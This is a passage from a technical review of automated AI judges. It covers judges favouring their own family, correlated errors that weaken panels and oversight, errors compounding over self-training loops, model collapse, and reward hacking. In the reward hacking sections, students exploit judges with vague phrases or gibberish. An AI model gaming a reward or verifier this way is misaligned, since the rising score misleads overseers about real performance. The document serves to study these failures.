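Koyama and colleagues have no human ratings of these captions, so they use the other judges' scores to estimate quality. Most of those judges are small open models. If Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly described a detail that they couldn't recognize, it would score its caption higher than they did, and its philautia score would rise even though the higher rating was deserved. Some of its 2.64 may therefore come from more accurate image recognition. The results also cover only one-sentence captions, and self-preference could be weaker or stronger for long answers or for questions with a definite answer.

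### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, handle the difficulty differently in a text-only study. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score twenty other models' answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the twenty models then judged its own answer against an equally good one twice, with the order swapped, and counted as showing self-preference only if it picked its own answer both times. From the rate at which this happened, Yang and colleagues subtracted the rate at which the same judge picked a designated answer both times when two other models had written the equally good pair.

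The results are in percentage points, so they show the size of the bias more directly than philautia scores do. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. In total, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear bias.

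Self-preference is therefore not universal among judges of text, although all twelve judges of captions showed it. The two projects tested almost entirely different models on different tasks, and they define quality differently. Yang and colleagues treat two answers as equal if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge them equal, so a judge whose criteria differ from theirs can appear to favour or disfavour itself. When people sorted a deliberately difficult selection of answers into groups of equal quality, the automatic method agreed with them on 79.8% of pairs.

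Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias of the strongly biased judges by 31.5% on average.

### Family preference

Since a judge may overrate its own work, developers often use a different model as judge. Koyama and colleagues' table shows why this isn't always enough. Without references, LLaVA-1.5 gave standardised scores of 1.40 to LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 to LLaVA-OneVision, about as high as the 1.26 it gave itself. Both models are successors to LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-NeXT reuses its connector and some of its instruction data, and LLaVA-OneVision learned from captions that a larger LLaVA-NeXT had written.

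Four of the twelve models use a Qwen language model: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. Of the 12 scores they gave one another, nine were above zero. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four models had more scores above zero. Molmo's developers had avoided captions written by proprietary models, but its language model still links it to Qwen. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other strongly, though they have no known link. Because OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data or design, Koyama and colleagues can't say whether they share data, a similar design or something else.

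These are correlations among a dozen models. Nobody added or removed a shared connector and then measured the preference again, so shared parts are a plausible but unproven explanation.

Self-preference and family preference can distort training when a judge compares answers from different models, as GPT-4V did in VLFeedback. In RLAIF-V, the same student writes both answers in a pair, so a judge's general preference for that student's style raises both scores and mostly cancels out. Shared mistakes don't cancel out, because they raise the score of only the answer that contains the mistake. For example, the student and the judge may both tend to report a kettle on a counter that has none, and the judge then favors the answer that mentions the kettle.

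### A measure of how similarly two models err

Ancestry is only a rough guide to whether two models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the overlap directly, using multiple-choice questions in text. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

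$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over all questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\, p_2(o \mid x)$$

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\,\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{n_x - 1}$$

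- $D$ is the set of questions and $|D|$ their number.
- $p_1(o \mid x)$ and $p_2(o \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$ of question $x$.
- $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option.
- $n_x$ is the number of options, so $1/(n_x-1)$ is the chance that two random wrong answers coincide.

Suppose two models always put all their probability on one of four options, and each is right 90% of the time. By chance they would agree on 81.3% of questions ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 / 3$). If they actually agree on 90%, $\kappa_p$ is $(0.900 - 0.813)/(1 - 0.813)$, or about 0.46. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

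Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this came from accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

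In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one text model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. The judge therefore marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong if its own answer was wrong. Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially models related to the judge, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This bias can arise without any preference for a familiar style, because the marking depends only on which option each model chose.

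Models often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong option more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The comparison with random guessing overstates how unusual this agreement is, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and two people who both erred would also agree more often than chance.

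Goel and colleagues also found that $\kappa_p$ rises with capability among 130 text models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so question difficulty explains little of the trend. If the trend continues, more capable judges will make fewer mistakes, but another capable model will be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

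### What a student gains from a different teacher

Similarity also affects how much a student can learn. Goel and colleagues tested this with weak-to-strong training, where a small model labels examples and a larger model trains on those labels, using 12 pairs of text models and 15 language tasks. On average, the student started at 75.1% accuracy. The teacher, after its own training on the task, scored 4.1 points above that on average, and the student finished an average of 7.4 points above its starting level, overtaking the teacher.

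Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. To see where the improvement came from, the researchers also trained each student on the true labels. On the test questions that the version trained on true labels got wrong but the small teacher got right, the student trained by the teacher was correct 42.2% of the time, so it must have learned some of this knowledge from the teacher.

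The evidence is again correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities. But it fits with the limits of self-feedback, because a teacher with different weaknesses can correct a misreading that the student makes every time.

### A panel of judges

If each judge favours itself, averaging several judges should dilute these preferences. Koyama and colleagues tested such a panel, POMMS, which combines the scores of several models using weights fitted to about 26,000 human ratings of captions. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's $\tau_b$, which is 100 when two sets of scores put the captions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

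| Judge | Philautia score | Agreement, Nebula | Agreement, Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| POMMS, three models | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| POMMS, five models | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

The three-model panel consists of GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B and Eagle2-9B. The five-model panel adds LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2. Koyama and colleagues recommend the five-model panel because its bias is closest to zero, but its agreement with people on Flickr8k-Expert is 2.5 points below GPT-4o's. The three-model panel did best on Flickr8k-Expert, which is the harder test because the weights come from Nebula's training examples.

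A panel can cancel out preferences that differ between judges, but not mistakes they share, and its low bias scores can hide those mistakes. Philautia-Eval measures how far a judge departs from the average of the judges, and a panel of those same judges will naturally be close to that average. If all twelve overrate a caption that mentions a beekeeper who isn't in the image, the panel will overrate it too and still have a philautia score near zero.

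### Three judges who share mistakes

Suppose three judges decide whether a description of the kitchen photograph is correct, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or when all three do:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single judge. If the judges always err together, the majority vote is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single judge. If they behave as one judge on a random half of the descriptions and independently on the rest, the error rate is 15.2%, halfway between the two.

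Some developers keep only the labels on which all judges agree. Shared mistakes do even more harm here:

| How errors coincide | Majority is wrong | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| Together half the time | 15.2% | 13.7% |
| Always together | 20.0% | 20.0% |

A unanimous verdict from independent judges is strong evidence, since only one in 65 is wrong, but that rises to about one in seven when the judges share half their behaviour. Debates held only where models disagree would also miss these errors.

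### How many independent votes a panel contains

Researchers often express this loss as an effective number of judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{\rho}}.$$

In the example where the judges act as a single judge half the time, the correlation is 0.5, so three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones. This number measures how much averaging the votes reduces random variation. It doesn't directly predict how often the majority will be right.

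*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to judges of text. Ten open judges, made from five models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The average error correlation was about the same for frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as for three Gemini models (0.40).

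Mistakes in the benchmark's labels may account for part of the 0.56 correlation. The three judges disagreed with the labels on only about 8% of pairs. If a few percent of the labels are wrong, accurate judges will all seem to err on those pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation for the ten open judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation much less.

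The errors of frontier and open judges were almost uncorrelated (0.07), and combining six frontier judges with five open ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the weaker judges also added errors of their own. On the general test, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

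Even a varied panel may not beat its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, another text-only study, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people per item. Together, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On another dataset, the panel reached 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that independent judges would have added. An earlier proposal for panels had reported better results, but Kohli notes that it compared the panel with the average judge rather than the best one.

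Judges of different designs can also make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All the models judged written work, such as essays and chatbot replies, against fixed criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria and checked how three language models had judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Majority votes did not clearly beat the best single judge.

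Some of these "errors" are open to dispute. Jev made 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, and in 62 of these cases the raters disagreed with each other. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, all the judges would miss those conventions for the same reason, and clearer criteria would help more than adding another judge.

### Shared mistakes about images

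The measurements of shared mistakes so far, by Goel, Kim, Hossain, Kohli, Rao and their colleagues, all come from text. With images, models' mistakes could be more alike if the models share an image encoder, or less alike if their encoders lose different details. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on three benchmarks of questions about images. Together, the 17 models were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, close to the figures for text. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right.

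Bugaud also tried counting votes within each family before combining the families, so that a large family couldn't outvote the rest. On questions where the majority had been wrong and the best model right, this raised accuracy by 18 to 26 points. Because such questions are rare, the effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller. His best method, a trained classifier that also accounts for each model's quality, added 0.6 to 2.5 points overall. The models in these tests answered questions instead of judging other models' answers, but a judge that would give the same wrong answer as a student is likely to accept it.

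One source of shared mistakes specific to vision-language models is insensitivity to the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measured how sensitive six models' answers were to blurring part of the picture. Pairs of models tended to make errors on the same examples when neither was sensitive to the image. Sensitivity scores for the same examples had an average correlation of 0.51 between models from the same family and 0.37 between models from different families. However, only four of the fifteen pairs came from the same family, and the difference was 0.05 on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present. A judge from another family is therefore somewhat more likely to be sensitive to the image when the student isn't, but this advantage may be very small for questions about whether an object is present.

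## Theory and simulation of errors growing over generations

If a judge accepts a student model's caption that mentions a kettle that isn't in the image, the student may go on to write the captions for the next round, or become the next judge. The evidence on whether the error then grows comes mostly from mathematics and from experiments with small models.

The LessWrong post *model driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* gives an early version of the worry. It responds to methods from 2022 that train language models on their own outputs. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own answers, rewrites them, and trains on the rewritten versions. The post argues that any fault in the original model's abilities or values can enter the feedback, and that training on that feedback could strengthen the fault. It suggests that people should keep the final judgement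 and use models only to help them notice problems.

This gives a reason to expect faults to pass from one model to the next, but it doesn't show whether they grow or shrink, or how fast. The author concedes that experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm, and quotes a case in which poor feedback helped. In that case, Anthropic found that its model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals.

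### A judge that picks one of two captions

Suppose a student captions photographs of kitchens, and a share $p$ of its captions mention an object that isn't there. It writes two captions for each photograph, a judge keeps one, and the next student learns only from the captions the judge kept. When exactly one of the two contains the error, the judge keeps that one with probability $q$. The share of wrong captions then becomes

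$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q.$$

Both captions are wrong with probability $p^2$, and the judge then has no correct caption to keep. Exactly one is wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$, and it survives with probability $q$. Subtracting $p$ from both sides shows the change in one round:

$$p' - p = (2q-1)\,p(1-p)$$

The error spreads if $q$ is above one half and recedes if $q$ is below it. Starting from 10% wrong captions, three rounds give these results:

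| Probability $q$ that the judge keeps the wrong caption | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11.8% | 13.9% | 16.3% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.4 | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.4% |

At $q = 0.6$, the share passes 50% in the twelfth round. After three rounds it has risen by only about six points, and improvements elsewhere could easily hide that rise in an overall test score.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They rest on several assumptions:

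- Every caption is simply right or wrong, and the error is equally likely on every photograph.
- The two captions are independent of each other.
- The judge's $q$ stays the same in every round.
- Each student reproduces exactly the error rate of the captions it learned from.
- No other training data enter the loop.

A real judge has a different $q$ for each kind of error. GPT-4o's informativeness bias suggests a $q$ well above one half for invented details that make a caption fuller. A judge that checks single claims, as in RLAIF-V, probably has a $q$ well below one half for errors about plainly visible objects. The same loop could therefore remove some hallucinations while spreading others.

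The formula above is a special case of a more general result. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses loops in which someone picks one of $K$ outputs and the next model trains on the picks. It assumes the chance of picking an output is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the output's reward. With two outputs and two levels of reward, its equation reduces to the formula above.

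Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ keeps rising, and rises faster when the outputs differ more in reward, until only the highest-scoring kind of output remains. A slight preference therefore leads to the same end point as a strong one, but takes longer. Choosing from more candidates speeds this up. With a preference that gives $q = 0.6$ between two captions, one round raises the error from 10% to 11.8% when choosing between two captions, and to 14.3% when choosing from a very large number. With that many candidates, $t$ rounds of picking have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback with $\beta = 1/t$, so each extra round weakens the student's tie to the starting model. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, they found that the process amplified the reward model's biases.

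Assuming that $q$ is fixed may be too optimistic. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies users whose tastes shift towards the outputs they see. If the model trains only on outputs that these users picked, the loop amplifies its initial biases, and whichever output had an early advantage eventually dominates. A judge retrained on its student's captions might behave similarly, with $q$ rising as the judge trains on more captions that mention kettles.

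### How much fresh human data limit the growth

Few developers would keep training only on a model's own output. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) work out how much human data protect against growing errors. Their example is an image tagger whose users post its tags online. Before each new version, people label $m$ new images and the current model labels $k$. The developers then retrain on both sets and all the earlier data. Taori and Hashimoto track one measurable bias, such as the share of healthcare workers that the model tags as nurses.

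Their result depends on a condition they call uniform faithfulness. A training method meets it with error $\delta$ if the trained model's bias differs from the bias of its training data by at most $\delta$ on average. This must be true for any labels the images might have, because the labels change as the loop runs. If it is, and if $\delta$ doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, the bias of every later model stays within

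$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

of the bias in the original human data, however many rounds follow.

Let $B$ be the largest excess bias that any model in the series reaches, and let $s = k/(m+k)$ be the share of new labels that come from models. Model labels never make up more than a share $s$ of the dataset, so the dataset's excess bias is at most $sB$. Training adds at most $\delta$, so $B \le sB + \delta$, which gives the bound above, $B \le \delta/(1-s)$. If models supply half of the new labels, the excess bias is at most $2\delta$, and if they supply 80%, it is at most $5\delta$. With no new human labels, the argument gives no finite bound.

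Bias can grow in this loop even without a judge. Suppose two thirds of a set of photographs show nurses and one third show doctors, and the two can't be told apart from the images. The most accurate policy is to tag everyone as a nurse. If these tags make up half of the next dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that samples its tags in proportion to their probability would be less accurate but keep the share at 67%.

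Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on two image tasks. In one, half of the images showed dogs, and they tracked how often the model answered "dog". After 90 rounds, this share had risen by 0.3 percentage points when models supplied half of the new labels and by 0.8 points when they supplied 80%. Accuracy improved by 2.4 and 1.6 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift toward "dog".

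The other task used imSitu, a dataset of photographs of people doing things such as cooking or jumping. For activities in which 70% of the people were women, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. Because the initial error was about 20 points, the bound soon passed 100% and no longer limited the possible results. After 16 rounds, the share predicted "female" reached 95% when models supplied half of the new labels and 97% when they supplied 80%. Predictions for activities with mostly men shifted further toward "male". Most of the distortion appeared in the first model, before any feedback, although a share that started at 90% could rise by at most 10 more points.

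They also ran 13 rounds with GPT-2, an early language model, to see how the method of choosing words affects the results. When the model sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks in its text rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7. This is more than the bound would allow, but the bound assumes uniform faithfulness, a condition beam search doesn't meet. Beam search also reduced the share of toxic outputs from 14.5% to 11.5% over the rounds. The first model was already less toxic than its training data and the loop increased that difference, so feedback can also amplify desirable departures from the data.

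Taori and Hashimoto assume that every model label enters the dataset, so their theorem doesn't directly cover a judge that keeps some outputs and discards others. The kitchen formula does cover that case. If human captions from the original mix, 10% of them wrong, make up half of every round's training data, then at $q = 0.6$ the error levels off at 12.1% instead of climbing towards 100%. Consistent with this, Ferbach and colleagues also prove that real data keep the loop within a bounded distance of the original distribution, while the average reward still ends up above its starting value.

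If people write captions entirely free of the error, it dies out at $q = 0.6$ when they supply slightly more than one sixth of the data. At $q = 0.9$, they need to supply about 44%. A small amount of human data may therefore be enough to remove a mild bias but not a strong one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports an example on CIFAR-10, where a limited share of real images failed to protect an image generator from preference labels that an attacker had corrupted.

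### Ten generations of captions and pictures

Model collapse is the decline of generative models that train on the outputs of earlier models. Researchers had mostly studied it in models that produce only text or only images. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, studied it in BLIP-2, which writes captions for images, and Stable Diffusion, which makes images from captions.

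The experiment started with 1,000 photographs and their captions from COCO. In each generation, BLIP-2 wrote new captions for the same photographs and then trained on them. In a separate run, Stable Diffusion made new pictures for the same human captions and trained on those. Each training pair therefore kept either its original photograph or its original caption. Both runs lasted ten generations, and no judge selected the better outputs. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the real pairs and on synthetic data from the original model alone.

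Stable Diffusion's pictures became more alike about four times as fast as in the run on real data. Their colours grew more saturated, and background details disappeared. Yet CLIP scores for the match between picture and caption improved, partly because the captions didn't mention the lost details.

Given prompts such as an occupation with no gender stated, the model also drew more and more women over the generations, even in occupations where it already drew mostly women. Hu and colleagues suspected that the change in colour was the cause. When they reduced the saturation after every generation, the gender balance moved back towards its starting point for most occupations. A bias can therefore grow as a side effect of an apparently harmless change, which makes it hard to predict from the training data.

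In text-only experiments, collapsing models had used fewer words, but BLIP-2 used about 200 more distinct tokens than the model trained on real captions. Its captions became more varied but less grammatical, and they overlapped less with human captions. Their content improved at first, with the CLIP match rising until the third generation and CIDEr, a caption score that is less sensitive to grammar, rising until the fifth. Both then declined. Most self-training experiments with vision-language models stop within the first five generations.

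Several changes to the loop affected the outcome. The table shows quality after ten generations. FID measures how much the generated pictures, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better. BLEU-4 measures how many word sequences a caption shares with human captions, so higher is better.

| Training data in each generation | Pictures, FID | Captions, BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latest outputs | 253.2 | 0.017 |
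| The same, generated with two sampling settings | 241.3 | 0.024 |
| Outputs of the original model only | 242.1 | 0.039 |
| Own outputs relabelled by a frozen model of the other kind | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Own outputs mixed with those of a different frozen model | 194.2 | 0.071 |
| Outputs of both models, which train together | 312.5 | 0.009 |

In the fourth row, a frozen BLIP-2 wrote a new caption for each generated picture, or a frozen Stable Diffusion generated a new picture for each generated caption. This slowed the decline, but training both models on each other's outputs made it worse. Mixing in outputs from a different model helped most. Giving Stable Diffusion more computing steps per picture also improved its quality in the tenth generation.

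Training for the same number of generations on the original model's pictures led to an FID of 242.1, close to the 253.2 of the full recursive loop. Much of the damage may therefore come from fine-tuning too long on 1,000 synthetic examples rather than from recursion. At the settings Hu and colleagues list, Stable Diffusion went through those examples about 16 times per generation and BLIP-2 about 32 times.

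The caption scores are harder to interpret. BLIP-2's original captions were already much longer than COCO's, which lowers their overlap with human captions regardless of quality. The scores for the plain loop and for relabelling also have overlapping margins (0.017 ± 0.012 and 0.032 ± 0.018). Hu and colleagues didn't count objects that the captions mention but the photographs don't show, so we can't tell from the experiment whether such errors would become more common over ten generations.

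### What counts as collapse

Whether these models collapsed depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, which sometimes contradict one another. They argue that the worst predictions rest on conditions that real developers don't create. The results of Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the definitions:

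| Definition of collapse | Stable Diffusion | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on real data gets worse at all | Yes | Yes on word overlap; content scores rose at first |
| Performance gets worse without limit | Ten generations can't show this | Ten generations can't show this |
| Outputs lose their variety | Yes | No, variety grew |
| Rare cases disappear | Probably, since background details vanished | No clear sign |
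| Outputs appear that real data wouldn't contain | Arguably, in the oversaturated pictures | Yes, in the ungrammatical captions |

The remaining definitions are a catastrophic loss of performance, the merging of distinct types of data, and a change in how much models gain from more data. Hu and colleagues didn't test the last two. Papers that use the first often don't specify how large a loss counts as catastrophic.

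Schaeffer and colleagues object most strongly that, in early experiments, researchers discarded all their data after each generation and trained the next model only on its predecessor's outputs. On the internet, synthetic data accumulate alongside older human data. Other researchers have shown that the error on real data grows without limit when each generation replaces the data, but not when data accumulate, even if the human share shrinks towards zero.

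Schaeffer and colleagues also ask how long collapse would take. In one simple model, each generation draws $D$ examples from the previous one and copies their proportions. Eventually only one kind of example remains, but the expected number of generations this takes is proportional to $D$ times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. For text on the scale of the internet, that means trillions of generations. Rare examples can disappear much sooner. One that should appear once in $D$ draws has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next generation. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose some rare cases and regard this as the real danger.

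The objection about data applies directly to Hu and colleagues' main runs, because they replaced the synthetic half of a tiny dataset in every generation. The runs are therefore poor evidence about the future of models trained on the whole internet. The best results in the first table also came from adding outside data, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect.

But Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately limit their argument to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from web-scale data. Self-training of vision-language models comes later and looks much more like the experiments they criticise. Calibrated Self-Rewarding, for instance, replaced the student's answers in every round but kept the same small set of images. Small datasets and replaced data are normal at this stage, so the objection is less reassuring for self-training.

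### Outputs and grades

Hu and colleagues trained their models on ungraded outputs, whereas AI feedback usually involves choosing between outputs. In the simple copying model, if 10% of captions mention a kettle and the next student copies a random sample of them, the expected share is still 10%. The share may drift by chance, but it drifts less as the sample grows. If the loop ran until only one kind of caption was left, it would be the kettle kind one time in ten. Adding a judge with $q = 0.6$ pushes the share up in every round, however large the dataset is.

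In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training in text models. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity, and then trained it repeatedly on its own outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

When each cycle fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on outputs from the previous cycle's model, the trait usually weakened or stayed the same. With enough data, it could last for 20 cycles without growing. In the version that used free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed clear growth. Superstitious optimism grew when 24 examples had instilled it but decayed when 26 had, which is roughly what chance drift with small samples would produce. In one case the trait reached nearly the maximum score, but by then the model was writing mostly strings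 of lucky emojis.

The results changed when Roe and colleagues used DPO. They marked the latest model's answers as better and the original model's as worse, and continued training from the latest model. The trait then grew reliably, in some runs until it could grow no further, and the text usually stayed more coherent than in the other experiments. When each cycle restarted from the original model, growth mostly disappeared, and the one exception stopped growing after the second cycle.

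These pairs are an extreme case, because a fixed rule always favoured the latest model's answers and no judge looked at them. The experiment shows how strongly a consistent preference can affect a model when each round starts from the previous round's weights, but it does not show that real judges have such a preference. RLAIF-V and Calibrated Self-Rewarding also carry weights over, but they score answers against the image, and both reduced hallucinations.

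Other training loops with grading have also produced improvements. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes an 11-billion-parameter judge trained on its own filtered data for four rounds. The share of generated data that passed the filter rose from 19% to 43%. That share could also rise if the judge were simply accepting more of its own mistakes, but a blind check by people suggests real progress. They rated the later reasoning better in 55% of 20 examples and the earlier reasoning better in 10%. The gains varied between types of task. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025), models that learned from one another's feedback improved on average across 15 benchmarks, then levelled off after the third round.

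In terms of the kitchen formula, these judges probably had a $q$ below one half for most of the errors that the benchmarks measure. An error with a $q$ above one half could still have spread unnoticed. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) describes a loop whose grader is fixed, like RLAIF-V's. Each new model proposes questions about images, but the original model always rewrites and filters them. This stops $q$ from drifting, but the grader can still have a fixed bias, and each round of training gives the student another chance to learn it.

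## Reinforcement learning against an automated judge

Testing a judge on a fixed collection of answers reveals its faults only as often as those answers trigger them. In reinforcement learning, the student keeps writing new answers, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more frequent, whether they score highly because they are good or because the judge is wrong. Answers that exploit a fault too rare to show up in a test can therefore come to make up most of what the student writes. This is how reward hacking arises, in which the reward goes up but the student does no better at the intended task.

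### How accuracy can fall while the reward rises

In an invented example, a student model answers questions about kitchen photographs. At first, 60% of its answers are correct, 39.9% contain a mistake that the judge usually catches, and 0.1% consist of a vague phrase, "the usual kitchen items", that the judge always accepts. Answers with mistakes receive an average reward of 0.1, and the vague phrase receives a reward of 1. Correct answers average 0.95 because the judge occasionally rejects one.

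With $\beta$ again setting the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward $r$, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means harder optimisation, with these results:

| $1/\beta$ | Correct | Mistakes | Vague phrase | Average reward |
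|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 98.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 80.2% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 0.96 |
| 150 | 24.9% | 0.0% | 75.1% | 0.99 |

The reward rises in every row, while accuracy climbs to nearly 99% and then collapses. Early on, training mostly removes the mistakes. Once they are gone, training can raise the reward only by replacing correct answers with the vague phrase, which scores 0.05 higher. A test of the judge on 500 of the student's original answers would have had a 61% chance of containing no vague phrase.

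*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training on automated checks and derives when the reward increases while correctness falls. The same pattern appeared in an experiment with a language model, and a correction based on audits of the checker reversed it.

In text-only mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the training reward with GPT-4o's judgments on 1,000 sampled questions at each checkpoint. When the reward came from a small verifier trained to mark answers, the two agreed for about 450 iterations and then diverged sharply. Most of the answers that fooled the verifier were single symbols or gibberish. A verifier without this training and a rule-based one both stayed stable, so training a model as a grader doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit.

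### Reward hacking in LLaVA-RLHF

Reward hacking in vision-language models dates back at least to LLaVA-RLHF. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first such model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers, at a cost of $3,000. They were told to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only to break ties. A reward model was trained on these choices, and LLaVA-RLHF was then trained against it.

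The reward model and the student both started from a supervised LLaVA model, so they had the same difficulty connecting words with images. In preliminary runs, the reward model sometimes missed the student's hallucinations, and the student's answers grew longer.

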